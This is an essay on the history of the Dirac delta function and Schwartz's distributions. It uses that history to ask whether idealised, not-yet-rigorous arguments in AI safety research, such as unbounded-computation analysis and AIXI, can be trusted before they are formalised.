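# Dirac's delta function and idealised arguments in AI safety: can an argument be trusted before it is made rigorous?

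## The question, and what is meant by idealised, unrigorous and unproved

Physicists use the Dirac delta function, written δ(x), for quantities concentrated at a single point, such as the charge of an idealised particle or the force of an instantaneous blow. Paul Dirac defined it as zero everywhere except at x = 0, with a total integral of 1, but no function in the mathematics of the day could satisfy both conditions. Physicists still got right answers with it for about twenty years before the mathematician Laurent Schwartz gave it a consistent meaning in the 1940s.

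AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, has similarly unrigorous arguments. Some concern agents with unlimited computing power. Others describe what happens after infinitely much data, or use words such as "goal" and "power" that have no agreed definition. A critic can object that nobody should rely on such arguments until someone has made them rigorous. One reply is that physicists who waited for Schwartz to make the delta function rigorous would have gone without two decades of correct results, so perhaps a safety argument need not wait either. Whether this reply works depends on what kept the physicists from error and whether anything similar keeps safety researchers from it. Nobody seems to have published a detailed comparison, so any parallel between the two fields is a conjecture that needs testing case by case.

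### Four ways to go wrong

"Idealised", "unrigorous" and "unproved" mean different things, though people often use them interchangeably. An argument is *rigorous* when all its terms are defined and every step could be written out as a formal proof. A claim with clear terms can still be unproved. An *idealised model*, such as a frictionless plane or an agent with unlimited computation (an *unbounded agent*), leaves out or exaggerates features of the real thing. Applying a conclusion from the model to the world requires a further premise, the *transfer assumption*, that what holds in the model also holds, closely enough, of the real system. A proof inside the model cannot establish this premise, because such a proof concerns only the model.

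An argument from a model to the world can therefore fail in four ways.

*A term is undefined.* If a will leaves a house to "the most deserving child", two honest executors might pick different heirs. *Unbounded analysis*, a reference entry for researchers in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend), gives an example from chess. A theorist describes a program that always plays the move with the greatest "ideal goodness" and represents goodness with a Greek letter, but discovers only when trying to write the program that nobody has specified how to compute it.

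*A step is unproved.* A cook who doubles a cake recipe assumes, without checking, that the baking time doubles too. Experts also rely on steps they haven't proved. Asvin G. recounts in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematical Experiments* (2025) that Vladimir Voevodsky and Mikhail Kapranov published a sophisticated proof in 1989, and that Carlos Simpson published an argument contradicting it in 1998. An unproved step may still be true. In 2016 the funder Open Philanthropy Project asked twelve reviewers to assess papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that long specialised in the mathematics of alignment. One reviewer found several gaps in the proof of a lemma behind a paper's main theorem, including a random quantity that the proof treated as fixed, but suspected that considerable effort would repair the proof. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *Comments on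 the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), agreed that the proof was "a bit lax" and reported that a colleague had posted clarifications.

*The transfer assumption is false.* A driver correctly divides the distance by the speed limit but arrives two hours late because the motorway is shut. *MIRI's Approach* (2015), a statement of the institute's method, gives an engineering example. In 2002, Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary algorithm to design an oscillating circuit. One of its solutions did not use the capacitors. Instead, it used the circuit board's tracks as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Tests on a simulated board without radio waves would not have revealed this possibility.

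A conclusion can be misread even when it is true. The danger is greatest with an *asymptotic result*, a theorem about what happens as time, data or computation grows without limit, because a reader may take it for an assurance about a system running today. Another of the 2016 reviewers described this problem in a property that MIRI had studied. The property guaranteed that a predictor would eventually exploit certain patterns, but it also allowed the predictor, on any real computing budget, to assign certainty to things it had not proved, as long as more computation would correct it.

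These faults are independent, and an argument can be rigorous and idealised at once. Claude Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) gives an example. If the rules of chess let a player pass, White could always force at least a draw. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black then faces the mirror image of White's position, so Black has no winning move either. Nothing in the proof is vague, but its players have the "unlimited intellect" of game theory and never err. A human playing White cannot learn from the theorem whether to move or to pass. Unlike Dirac's symbol, Shannon's theorem has no missing definition, and only the transfer assumption separates it from practice.

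### Solving a problem with unlimited computing power

Alignment researchers have often started from such models on purpose. Unbounded analysis means working out what a program would do with a physically impossible amount of computing power. Chess is the standard example because Shannon's recipe for perfect play is short. The program lists every legal move, then every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game. The list is finite because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The program marks each ending as won, drawn or lost, then works backwards to the current position, assuming that each player always chooses the move that is best for them.

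With about 30 legal moves at each turn, one move by each side multiplies the number of possible variations by roughly 1,000, so a game of 40 moves has about 10¹²⁰. A machine that examined a million variations a second would need, on Shannon's estimate, over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move (the correct figure is about 10¹⁰⁶). Shannon concluded that a machine should aim for skilful chess rather than perfect chess. The practical design in the same paper still reasons backward, but from approximate scores. It looks a few moves ahead and scores the positions it reaches with a rough formula, in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1, with small corrections for mobility and weak pawns. Even so, the computer Deep Blue did not beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, 47 years later. Programmers first needed several new ideas, including alpha-beta pruning,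 which skips branches of the search that cannot affect the choice of move.

An earlier failure helps show what the idealised solution contributed. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a touring chess automaton, hid a human player. He also argued that no machine could play chess, because each step in a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas moves in chess do not. According to *Unbounded analysis*, Poe lacked the concept of searching a tree of moves, and better gears would not have helped. Shannon faulted a different step in the same essay, the assumption that a machine able to win sometimes could as easily be made to win always. Poe was right about the hidden player for partly bad reasons, so a correct conclusion does not by itself show that the reasoning behind it is sound.

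The central argument for the method generalises from Poe. The claim is that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power is confused about what the problem involves, and certainly cannot solve it on a real computer. The second part is true, since any program that runs on a real computer would also run on an unlimited one. But the argument does not show that researchers should look for the unbounded solution first. People can also reach a working program by trial and error and still understand it poorly, and modern AI has largely developed this way. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind describes a field that advanced by optimising performance on benchmarks while theory lagged. MIRI's answer was that trial and error is acceptable only where mistakes are tolerable, and that people would want unusually strong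 grounds for confidence before they began testing a system more intelligent than themselves. Nguyen does not share MIRI's programme, but his view on this point is similar. He argues that good benchmark scores may be enough for building capable systems, but that alignment also concerns what a system must never do, which requires clear concepts and real understanding.

MIRI tried the test on a deliberately crude goal, in which a computer the size of Jupiter must make as much diamond as possible. A brute-force recipe exists for a similar task, getting a high score out of an indestructible box. The computer treats every program up to some length as a hypothesis about the box, discards those that contradict the observations, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest predicted score. The recipe fails for diamond because the surviving programs predict what the computer's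 sensors will register, but nothing in them is labelled "carbon atom", so the computer cannot count the diamond in a predicted future. Extra speed would not fix this, so researchers can use the exercise to tell missing ideas from missing hardware.

The entry gives further reasons for the method. A precise specification makes criticism hard to evade. Once Marcus Hutter had completely defined AIXI, an unbounded agent, nobody could answer an objection to its behaviour by claiming to have meant something else. More powerful systems may also resemble the ideal more closely and show fewer quirks of their particular code, as chess programs have come to do. Finally, some phenomena of interest, such as an agent redesigning itself, were very hard to reproduce in the AI programs that existed when the entry was written. This last reason is dated, and a reader's note warns that "current" there refers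 to a decade ago.

The entry also warns of pitfalls. Nobody can run the code, so errors that a crash would expose can go unnoticed. A researcher may also simplify away the hard part, and one warning sign is that the paper was too easy to write. For example, a researcher might ask how an agent could come to trust a successor that it builds, and use a model in which the agent can simulate the successor exactly. This answers the question immediately, but the answer is useless because the agent must then be larger than its successor, and the question was interesting only for successors at least as powerful as the agent. The entry recommends writing down what the simplification removed and checking that the next attempt includes it.

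The confusion may also be hidden in a leftover term. Good specifications exist for an agent that interacts with its environment only through its senses and actions. But a real machine is part of its environment, and could drop an anvil on its own hardware. A theorist can appear to handle this by adding a term for the expected utility of everything that changes or destroys that hardware. The formula then looks complete, but nobody can compute the new term, so it is in effect another undefined term.

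Unlimited computing is one of several idealisations. Such models often also assume that the agent knows its environment perfectly, or that the environment does not change while the agent thinks. Each idealisation needs its own transfer assumption, and a good argument for one does not support the others.

### Theory without experiments

Researchers can know the pitfalls and still not notice when they have fallen into one, and alignment researchers disagree about whether mathematics alone is enough to detect this. Alex Altair, the author of *Agent foundations* (2025), works in the field of that name, which tries to say mathematically what an agent is and what kinds are possible. Altair finds it hard to think of a relevant experiment, arguing that powerful agents do not yet exist, that building them for an experiment would be too dangerous, and that existing models do not display the phenomenon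 in question. Altair cites the precedent of Alan Turing, who worked out the theory of computation in 1936 and probably never needed an experiment to get past an obstacle. The premise that there is nothing to experiment on grows weaker with every generation of AI agents, but the comparison with Turing does not depend on that premise.

An anonymous reader, who claimed to be an outsider to AI safety, objected in a comment on the post that mathematics gives an impression of certainty that is "entirely unjustified" until somebody shows that the model suits the problem. The reader argued that we can already study humans and present AI systems, and that if a theory of agency teaches us nothing about either, we have little reason to trust it about more advanced machines. The reader added that the famous successes of pure thought are a biased sample, because people don't retell the stories of elegant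 mathematics that found no use. Another reader answered that most experiments are forgotten too, and that thought experiments and mathematics gave science relativity and information theory. The critic replied that such ideas earned their standing when scientists checked them against observation. That is a fair point about relativity, but it has less force against Turing's theorems, which could be proved without experiments, although it still took experience with real machines to learn when they matter.

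Vanessa Kosoy, who is building a theory of agents on the mathematics of machine learning, questions how far experimental results reach. In Will Petillo's *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy points out that deep learning, the technique behind current AI, came mostly from trial and error, and that no good theory explains why it works. An AI capable of defending people against dangerous AI would have to operate far outside the data it learned from, and Kosoy finds it "extremely unclear" whether it would stay aligned there. If that is right, experimenters need a transfer assumption as much as theorists do. Theorists assume that results about a model carry over to a real machine, and experimenters assume that results from today's machines carry over to later, stronger ones.

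Time also matters to the dispute. According to Kosoy, MIRI has turned from theory to outreach and policy because its people came to believe that dangerous systems would arrive before the theory was ready. Kosoy, who expected such systems to be decades away, replied that policy only gains time, and that working on theory is the most important use of that time.

The 2016 reviews of MIRI's papers show a narrower version of the same disagreement. One reviewer doubted that asymptotic behaviour was the right thing to worry about and wanted to know whether a fixed system behaves reasonably. The reviewer's example of good research was double Q-learning, which corrects a popular learning algorithm's tendency to overestimate future rewards. Soares agreed that such work was valuable but thought other people would do it anyway, and suspected that they really disagreed about how hard it is to align a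 very capable system whose reasoning nobody understands in principle. Another reviewer doubted that obstacles found in formal logic would trouble practical systems, which reason by rules of thumb. Soares answered that if the rules of thumb approximate something that would not work, they probably will not work either. This assumes that negative results transfer from idealised systems to practical ones, which is no safer than assuming that positive results do. Soares also agreed with a reviewer that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid an obstacle that affects reasoning by proof.

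Experiments can test some idealised theories. Nguyen cites theories that let the width of a neural network go to infinity. No such network exists, but the simplified mathematics predicts how the best training settings, such as the learning rate, change as models grow, and engineers can test those predictions on networks of ordinary size. Most of the arguments that worry safety researchers cannot be checked so easily.

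The delta function is a useful example because we can follow its whole history, from first use to definition. Other episodes from physics and mathematics, some of them failures, provide a contrast. The first cases from AI safety are AIXI, with the claims people have drawn from it, and the argument that coherent or capable agents tend to seek power. Next are programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, and two theories whose guarantees hold only in a limit, logical induction and singular learning theory. The last is AI safety via debate, which models a contest before human judges on a theorem about computational complexity. Machine-checked proofs and graded heuristic estimates are newer tools for making such arguments rigorous. The aim in each case is to find out which of the four faults the formal treatment removed and which it left.

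## The delta function before 1945: how it was used and why no function fits it

Dirac introduced his symbol in 1927, but by then mathematicians and physicists had been using the same device for about a century. It uses an integral to pick out the value of a function at one point. Suppose a curve has an area of 1 beneath it, nearly all of it very close to the point a. Multiplying the curve by a function F and integrating gives a weighted average of F near a, which is close to F(a) if F varies smoothly. Narrower curves give better approximations, but no function gives exactly F(a) for every smooth F.

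### A century of narrow curves

Joseph Fourier, who built functions by adding waves, probably used the delta function first, in 1822. Waves of every frequency, added in equal strength, cancel everywhere except at one point, where they reinforce one another. Fourier relied on this cancellation to recover a function from its waves.

Katz and Tall (2012), in *A Cauchy-Dirac Delta Function*, take that attribution from the historian Detlef Laugwitz, but their own subject is Augustin-Louis Cauchy, who published an explicit formula in 1827. Cauchy used the curve α/(α² + (μ − a)²), where α is infinitely small. The curve has height 1/α at μ = a, is almost zero at any ordinary distance from a, and has a total area of π. He could therefore write

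½ ∫ F(μ) · α/(α² + (μ − a)²) dμ = (π/2) F(a),

where the integral runs from a − ε to a + ε and ε is also infinitely small.

Historians disagree about what this means. Jesper Lützen restated it as a limit in which α shrinks towards zero. Kanovei, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *A Philosophical History of Infinitesimals*, object that Cauchy's α was an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Lützen's reading needs only ordinary curves, one for each value of α, and doesn't require a last one. The infinitesimal reading needs just one curve, but it relies on a number system that Abraham Robinson first made rigorous in the 1960s.

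In a second text of 1827, Cauchy used a similar curve while trying to prove that the Fourier series of any continuous function converges. Katz and Tall judge the step with infinitesimals correct, but say the proof could not have worked because continuity alone does not guarantee convergence.

Gustav Kirchhoff used the delta function in 1882 in work on Huygens' principle, the idea that each point of an advancing wave acts as a source of new waves. He described a function that is zero for all finite positive or negative values of its argument, is positive for infinitely small values, and has a total integral of 1. According to *On the Dirac-Infeld-Plebanski delta function* (2007), he also remarked that a very narrow bell curve approximates this function.

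Oliver Heaviside, a self-taught English electrical engineer, reached the delta function by another route. In an 1895 article on impulsive currents, he considered a quantity that is zero before time 0 and constant afterwards, such as a charge that appears all at once. Its rate of change is infinite at time 0 and zero at every other moment, yet the total change equals the size of the jump. For a jump of size 1, Heaviside called this rate of change a function "wholly concentrated at the moment t = 0, of total amount 1". Jackson (2007), in *Examples of the Zeroth Theorem of the History of Science*, thinks Heaviside arguably deserves the credit for the delta function. Heaviside treated the impulse as an object in its own right, whereas earlier authors had put narrow curves inside integrals and taken a limit at the end.

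Laugwitz argued that pure mathematicians lost sight of such objects because, once they had rebuilt calculus without infinitesimals in the nineteenth century, they had no way to say what Cauchy's curve was. Błaszczyk, Katz and Sherry (2012), in *Ten Misconceptions from the History of Analysis and Their Debunking*, accordingly list as a misconception the view that justifying Dirac's symbol was a spectacular success for rigorous analysis. These writers advocate infinitesimals, and Kirchhoff and Heaviside evidently managed without a rigorous theory of them. But if Laugwitz is right, higher standards of rigour delayed the mathematical study of a useful idea.

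### What quantum mechanics needed

By 1926 physicists had two versions of quantum mechanics. In Werner Heisenberg's matrix mechanics, a physical quantity is an infinite table of numbers, or matrix, whose rows and columns correspond to separate states such as the energy levels of an atom. In Erwin Schrödinger's wave mechanics, a particle has a wave function, which varies continuously with position. The two versions looked very different but gave the same results where physicists could compare them.

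Dirac and Pascual Jordan independently found a theory that contained both matrix mechanics and wave mechanics, and submitted their papers sixteen days apart in December 1926. *(Never) Mind your p's and q's* (Duncan and Janssen, 2012) describes how their approaches differed. Dirac started from the rules for converting one matrix description of a system into another, and showed that Schrödinger's wave functions are the entries of the table that converts between position and energy. Jordan started from axioms about probability, but Heisenberg complained to Wolfgang Pauli that they were "so intangible and undefined" that he could make nothing of them.

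Both versions needed tables with a row for every point on a line, and such tables have no ordinary *unit matrix*, the matrix that leaves any other unchanged when the two are multiplied. With rows and columns numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the unit matrix has a 1 wherever the row and column numbers agree and a 0 everywhere else. To multiply it into a list of numbers v, one adds up its entries times the entries of v, and only the matching term survives. If the labels are continuous, the sum becomes an integral:

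∫ I(x, y) v(y) dy = v(x).

A continuous identity matrix can't have 1s on its diagonal, because a single point contributes nothing to an integral. Its entries have to be δ(x − y). Dirac introduced the symbol for this purpose in *The Physical Interpretation of the Quantum Dynamics* (1927), remarking that one "cannot go far" with continuous matrices without it. He had a degree in electrical engineering, and later said that "all electrical engineers are familiar with the idea of a pulse".

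The textbook that followed, Dirac's *The Principles of Quantum Mechanics* (1930), used the symbol for states of exact position. Physicists wanted to write any state of a particle as a combination of states of exact position, with a coefficient for each point. Finite coefficients cannot reproduce the state "exactly at q", because all the weight would have to fall on one point out of a continuum. To avoid treating such states as exceptions throughout the theory, Dirac allowed infinite coefficients of a certain type. He compared this to the way geometers say that parallel lines meet at infinity, so that the rule that two lines meet in a point has no exceptions.

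### Why no function fits

In symbols, Dirac's two conditions are

δ(x) = 0 for every x except 0, and ∫ δ(x) dx = 1 over the whole line.

If a function satisfies the first condition and has a finite value c at 0, the region under its graph fits inside a box of height c and width w, for any width w, however small. Its area is therefore at most cw for every w, so it must be 0. The integral is still 0 if the value at 0 is infinite. Henri Lebesgue's theory of integration, the standard one by Dirac's time, handles this case by cutting the function off at height n, integrating, and letting n grow. The integral is 0 for every n, so the limit is also 0. The second condition requires the integral to be 1, so no function can meet both conditions.

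Defining infinite height times zero width as 1 does not make δ a function. *A quick description for engineering students of distributions* (2018) warns that careless use of "∞ · 0 = 1" leads to wrong conclusions, and 2δ provides an example. Like δ, it is zero away from 0 and infinite at 0, so the rule makes its integral 1 when it should be 2. The values of δ therefore leave its integral open, whereas a function is fully determined by its values.

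Dirac acknowledged in the 1927 paper that δ is "not a proper function of x" and can only be regarded as the limit of a sequence of functions, and in the textbook he called it an "improper function". In a later edition, he pictured a function that is zero outside a small interval around 0 and large enough inside it for the area to be 1, and then let the interval shrink. The function's exact shape does not matter so long as it has no needlessly wild variations.

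With this picture in mind, the most useful property of δ is easy to see. The *sifting rule* states that

∫ f(x) δ(x) dx = f(0)

for any continuous function f. A box of area 1 gives the average of f over the box, and as the box narrows this average approaches f(0). Continuity is necessary. If f jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, a box just to the right of 0 gives 1 and a box just to the left gives 0, however narrow they are.

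The definition has a second, less obvious flaw, which is that it does not single out δ. Dirac also used a derivative, δ′, with the rule ∫ f(x) δ′(x) dx = −f′(0). It is zero away from 0, and its total integral is 0 because the derivative of a constant is 0. So δ + δ′ meets both of Dirac's conditions, yet under an integral it gives f(0) − f′(0) instead of f(0). The sifting rule therefore does not follow from the conditions alone. Dirac nevertheless argued more than once that an expression must be equal to δ because it met them. One case was the formula

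∫ δ(a − x) δ(x − b) dx = δ(a − b),

which he checked by showing that the left side vanishes when a and b differ, and that integrating it over b gives 1. Besides relying on the incomplete definition, the check reverses the order of two integrations without proving that this is allowed. The formula is correct all the same.

### Dirac's two safeguards

Physicists could work with such a defective definition because they did not use everything it seemed to permit. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quantum Theory and Mathematical Rigor* (2004), Dirac had two reasons not to worry. One was *restricted use*: the symbol belongs only where it will end up as a factor under an integral, so nobody should ask for its value at a particular point. Dirac did write equations without an integral sign, such as x δ(x) = 0, but they can be read as statements about integrals. Multiplying both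 sides by a continuous function f and integrating gives 0 · f(0) = 0 on the left and 0 on the right.

The restriction matters most when δ is multiplied by itself. In quantum mechanics a probability is the square of a quantity called an amplitude, and in Jordan's theory the amplitude that relates position to itself is a delta function. Duncan (2024), in *Von Neumann's 1927 Trilogy on the Foundations of Quantum Mechanics. Annotated Translations*, calls this particularly embarrassing for a theory built on probabilities, because the square is nonsense. A box of width w and height 1/w has area 1, but its square has area 1/w, which is 10 at a width of 0.1, 100 at a width of 0.01, and grows without limit as w shrinks. Dirac faced a related problem with states of exact position, for which the usual formula for the average of a measured quantity would give the number 1 an average of infinity. He therefore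 warned in his textbook that the laws connecting the theory with measurement hold only for states normalised in the ordinary way.

The other safeguard was *eliminability*. Dirac stated in 1930 that anyone could rewrite an equation containing δ in an "equivalent but usually more cumbersome form" without it, so the symbol was merely convenient notation. Here is how that works for the sifting rule. Let H be the step function, 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, and treat δ as its derivative, as Heaviside did. Integration by parts from −1 to 1 turns ∫ f(x) δ(x) dx into

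f(1) − ∫ f′(x) dx, with the new integral running from 0 to 1.

If f has a continuous derivative, this expression contains only ordinary functions and equals f(1) − (f(1) − f(0)) = f(0). But the formula is longer and involves an irrelevant endpoint.

Dirac asserted that such rewriting was always possible but did not prove it. In the 1927 paper he had been more cautious, promising correct results for "practically all the purposes of quantum mechanics". He located the theory's lack of rigour in the abstract symbols for states, which he differentiated and integrated without having defined those operations, and said that δ was safe wherever those operations were permissible. A reader in 1930 could therefore check the method in each calculation but had to take the general claim on trust.

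### Two calculations

The simplest check is to replace δ with a box and see how much the answer changes. For f(x) = cos x, the sifting rule gives cos 0 = 1. A box of width 0.1 and height 10, centred at 0, gives 20 sin(0.05), or about 0.99958.

The second calculation concerns a particle held by a very narrow attraction. In units where its mass and ħ, Planck's constant divided by 2π, are both 1, the wave function ψ of a particle on a line with an attractive "delta well" of strength 1 satisfies

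−½ψ″ − δ(x)ψ = Eψ,

where E is the energy. Away from 0 the δ term vanishes, and a wave function that dies away on both sides must have the form e^(−κ|x|), with E = −κ²/2. To find κ, integrate the equation over a tiny interval around 0. The right side contributes nothing as the interval shrinks. By the sifting rule the δ term contributes −ψ(0), which is −1. The first term contributes minus half the change in slope, and since the slope goes from κ to −κ, this is κ. Hence κ = 1 and E = −0.5.

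We now replace the delta well with an ordinary square well of width w and depth 1/w, which has the same area. Inside the well, ψ is cos(kx), with k² = 2(1/w + E), and outside the well it decays as before. The two pieces must agree in value and slope at the edge, which requires k tan(kw/2) = κ. Solving this numerically gives the energies below.

| Width of box or well | Result for cos x | Energy of bound state |
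|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95885 | −0.308 |
| 0.1 | 0.99958 | −0.469 |
| 0.01 | 0.999996 | −0.497 |
| δ | 1 | −0.5 |

Both columns approach the δ value, but at different speeds. At width 0.1 the error is 0.04% for the cosine and about 6% for the energy. Making the box ten times narrower cuts the cosine error about a hundredfold but the energy error only about tenfold. At width 1 the delta well overestimates the binding energy by more than 60%, because the bound particle's wave function falls off over a distance of about 1 and a well of that width is not narrow by comparison.

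The shape matters too. Cauchy's curve, scaled to area 1 and made 0.1 wide at half its height, gives 0.951 for the cosine because it has long tails. It must be about 120 times narrower to be as accurate as the box. Dirac was right that the shape makes no difference in the limit, but a physicist with a real well of finite width needs to know how close the well is to that limit. Here a short calculation can test the transfer assumption.

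### Von Neumann's alternative

John von Neumann, a mathematician who arrived in Göttingen in 1926, aged 22, did not think safeguards were enough. In the first of three papers on quantum mechanics in 1927, he listed Dirac's two conditions and called them "absurd". Yet he had just worked with David Hilbert and Lothar Nordheim on a version of Jordan's theory that needed δ. They represented every operation on wave functions as an integral, and the operation that leaves a function unchanged can be written that way only with a delta function.

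Von Neumann restated the objection in the preface to his 1932 book, *Mathematical Foundations of Quantum Mechanics*. He praised the elegance of Dirac's formulation but would not accept it because it depended on an "improper function with self-contradictory properties", which he called a mathematical fiction. He also rejected Dirac's assumption that every self-adjoint operator, the kind that represents a measurable quantity, can be put in diagonal form. He proposed to replace Dirac's method rather than repair it, writing that the correct theory needed "a procedure differing from the very beginning" (quoted in *Chasing Individuation*, 2016).

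Von Neumann instead worked in what he named *Hilbert space*. Wave mechanics uses functions ψ for which ∫ |ψ|² dx is finite. Given a suitable infinite list of standard functions, every such ψ is a sum of them with coefficients c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, and the sum of the |cₙ|² equals the integral of |ψ|². Conversely, every list of coefficients for which the sum of the |cₙ|² is finite corresponds to some ψ. Wave mechanics works with the functions and matrix mechanics with the lists, so they are the same theory in two notations. Because the coefficients are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, the proof doesn't need a continuous unit matrix. Schrödinger had come close to this proof, but he had allowed only continuous functions, and some lists don't correspond to any continuous function. Von Neumann used Lebesgue's integral and counted two functions as the same if they differ only on a set of total length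 zero, so a function that is zero except at one point counts as the zero function.

Von Neumann had to give up states of exact position, and he used intervals instead, arguing that every measurement has limited precision. To ask whether a particle is in an interval, one applies a *projection operator*, which leaves ψ unchanged inside the interval and sets it to zero outside. The probability of finding the particle there is the integral of |ψ|² over the interval. This probability goes to zero as the length of the interval does, and nothing becomes infinite.

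Von Neumann's alternative was incomplete in 1927. It required him to build each measurable quantity from projections. Mathematicians had proved this possible for bounded operators, roughly those whose possible values have a limit on their size, but position and momentum are unbounded. Duncan explains that von Neumann constructed the projections for these two and left the general case open. His theory also contained an unproved step, but it defined all its terms, and readers could see exactly what remained to be proved.

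Von Neumann was right that no function has the properties Dirac gave δ, but Dirac had never claimed otherwise. Von Neumann objected to δ because it was undefined, not because it had led to a wrong prediction. The Hilbert space formulation showed that quantum mechanics could do without δ, but it did not explain why calculations that used δ kept giving correct results. That question remained open until Schwartz defined δ as something other than a function.

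Rigour also did not settle whether Hilbert space was the best framework for physics. In 1935 von Neumann told the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff, "I do not believe in Hilbert space anymore". One of his complaints, published with Francis Murray, was that an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space provides no properly normalised probabilities for measurement outcomes before anything is known about the system. His intended replacement turned out not to be the generalisation he had hoped for, and physicists kept using both Hilbert space and the delta function.

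## Schwartz's distributions: what they confirmed and what they ruled out

Laurent Schwartz worked out a consistent definition of δ in November 1944, according to the encyclopedia entry *Schwartz, Laurent*. He began publishing the theory in 1945 and set it out in full in a treatise of 1950–51. He received the Fields Medal for it in 1950, as Lützen (1982) records in *Schwartz' Creation of the Theory of Distributions*. Schwartz's forerunner, the Russian mathematician Sergei Sobolev, was using a derivative that works for functions with jumps and corners by 1936.

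The earlier difficulty came from the order of two operations. Suppose a box just to the right of 0 has width 1/n and height n. At any fixed point, its height is eventually 0 as n grows, so letting n grow before integrating gives 0, while integrating first gives 1. International Tables for Crystallography (2006) explains that the integrals behave regularly, not the boxes. Schwartz therefore stopped looking for a function that the boxes approach and used the sifting rule itself to define δ as the rule that turns a function φ into the number φ(0).

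### Defining δ by what it does

The functions φ have to be well behaved. A *test function* is smooth, meaning that it has derivatives of every order, and it vanishes outside some bounded region. An example is exp(−1/(1 − x²)) for x between −1 and 1, and 0 everywhere else. A *distribution* T is a rule that assigns a number T(φ) to each test function and meets two conditions:

- It is linear, so T(aφ + bψ) = aT(φ) + bT(ψ) for any numbers a and b.
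- It is continuous, so if a sequence of test functions shrinks to zero, the numbers that T assigns to them do too. "Shrinks to zero" means that the functions all vanish outside one fixed interval, and that they and each of their derivatives tend uniformly to 0.

Because the interval is fixed, the functions φ(x/n)/n do not count as shrinking to zero. They become lower as n grows, but also wider, so their area stays the same.

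Any ordinary function g gives a distribution, the rule that takes φ to ∫ g(x)φ(x) dx. The delta function is the rule

δ(φ) = φ(0).

This definition avoids both flaws in Dirac's. It doesn't mention a value at 0 or an area under a curve, so it doesn't contradict the theory of integration. It also picks out a single object, since δ and δ + δ′ are now different rules.

Derivatives come from integration by parts. If g has an ordinary derivative, then

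∫ g′(x)φ(x) dx = −∫ g(x)φ′(x) dx,

with no endpoint terms, because φ is 0 far from the origin. The right side makes sense even when g has no derivative, so Schwartz used it as the definition for every distribution: T′(φ) = −T(φ′). For the step function H, which jumps from 0 to 1 at x = 0, this gives

H′(φ) = −∫ φ′(x) dx = φ(0), with the integral running from 0 to infinity.

So H′ = δ, as Heaviside had thought. Applying the definition again gives δ′(φ) = −φ′(0), which is Dirac's rule. Every distribution has derivatives of every order because every test function does.

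### What the theory confirmed

Dirac's working rules became short theorems. The product of a smooth function f and a distribution T is defined by (fT)(φ) = T(fφ). So xδ takes every test function φ to 0 · φ(0) = 0, which proves Dirac's rule xδ = 0. His formula ∫ δ(a − x)δ(x − b) dx = δ(a − b) can also be proved, because both sides take a test function φ(a, b) to ∫ φ(x, x) dx.

The theory also covers functions that do not behave like a narrowing box. Fourier's method of adding waves produces the functions sin(nx)/(πx). Away from 0, their values keep oscillating as n grows instead of converging. Koczan and Stachura (2025), in *On regularizations of the integral representation of Dirac delta function*, prove in elementary steps that these functions still tend to δ as distributions. The oscillations cancel when the functions are multiplied by a test function and integrated.

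Schwartz also proved a general result in support of Dirac's claim of eliminability. Within any bounded region, every distribution is a sum of derivatives of continuous functions. For δ the continuous function is |x|/2, whose slope jumps from −½ to ½ at 0. Moving both derivatives onto the test function gives

φ(0) = ½ ∫ |x| φ″(x) dx,

which contains only ordinary functions. Gsponer (2008), in *The sequence of ideas in a re-discovery of the Colombeau algebras*, adds that distributions form the smallest space in which one can differentiate every continuous function as often as one likes. Schwartz had added no more objects than differentiation required.

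States of exact position and momentum, which von Neumann had given up, took longer. In the 1950s Israel Gelfand and his collaborators used distributions to restore them in a structure called a *rigged Hilbert space* ("rigged" as in a fully equipped ship). In this structure, von Neumann's Hilbert space contains a smaller space of very well-behaved wave functions, which serve as test functions, and is itself contained in a larger space of distributions on them. The state "exactly at q" is the distribution that takes φ to φ(q). A state of exact momentum is an endless wave, so ∫ |ψ|² dx is infinite, but the wave's integral against a test function is finite. A theorem guarantees, under stated conditions on the operator, that there are enough of these generalised states to build up the ordinary ones. Dirac had assumed this, and von Neumann had objected. Arno Böhm and John Roberts independently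 rebuilt quantum mechanics on this basis in 1966.

The repair required choosing a set of test functions, a choice Dirac had not known he was making. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the possible values of momentum depend on this choice. If the test functions only have to fall off faster than any power of x, momentum takes real values, as it should. If they must vanish outside a bounded region, every complex number is also a possible value, because even an exponentially growing wave has a finite integral when multiplied by such a function. Physicists sometimes want complex values, for instance to describe the energy of a decaying state. The outer layer also has no inner product, the operation that yields probabilities in Hilbert space, so the squared delta function that caused trouble in Jordan's theory is still meaningless.

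### Two values for one product

Schwartz's theory multiplies a distribution by a smooth function but offers no general way to multiply two distributions. Even the integral of δ from 0 to infinity is undefined, because it is the integral of Hδ, and the step function H jumps at 0, where δ is concentrated. *Some problems with the use of the Dirac delta function I* reports that some textbooks set this integral to ½ and others to 1. With ½, a point charge at the origin in spherical coordinates has density δ(r)/(2πr²), and with 1 it has density δ(r)/(4πr²). Either convention works if used consistently, but combining formulas from textbooks that use different conventions can cause errors.

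One might hope to settle the value of Hδ by calculation. The step function takes only the values 0 and 1, so H² = H. Differentiating both sides with the product rule gives 2Hδ = δ, and hence

Hδ = δ/2.

But H³ = H as well. Differentiating that gives 3H²δ = δ, and since H² = H, this means

Hδ = δ/3.

Together the two results imply δ = 0, although each step looks like routine algebra. Colombeau's *Generalized Functions and Infinitesimals* uses this calculation as a simplified version of Schwartz's proof that a general product is impossible.

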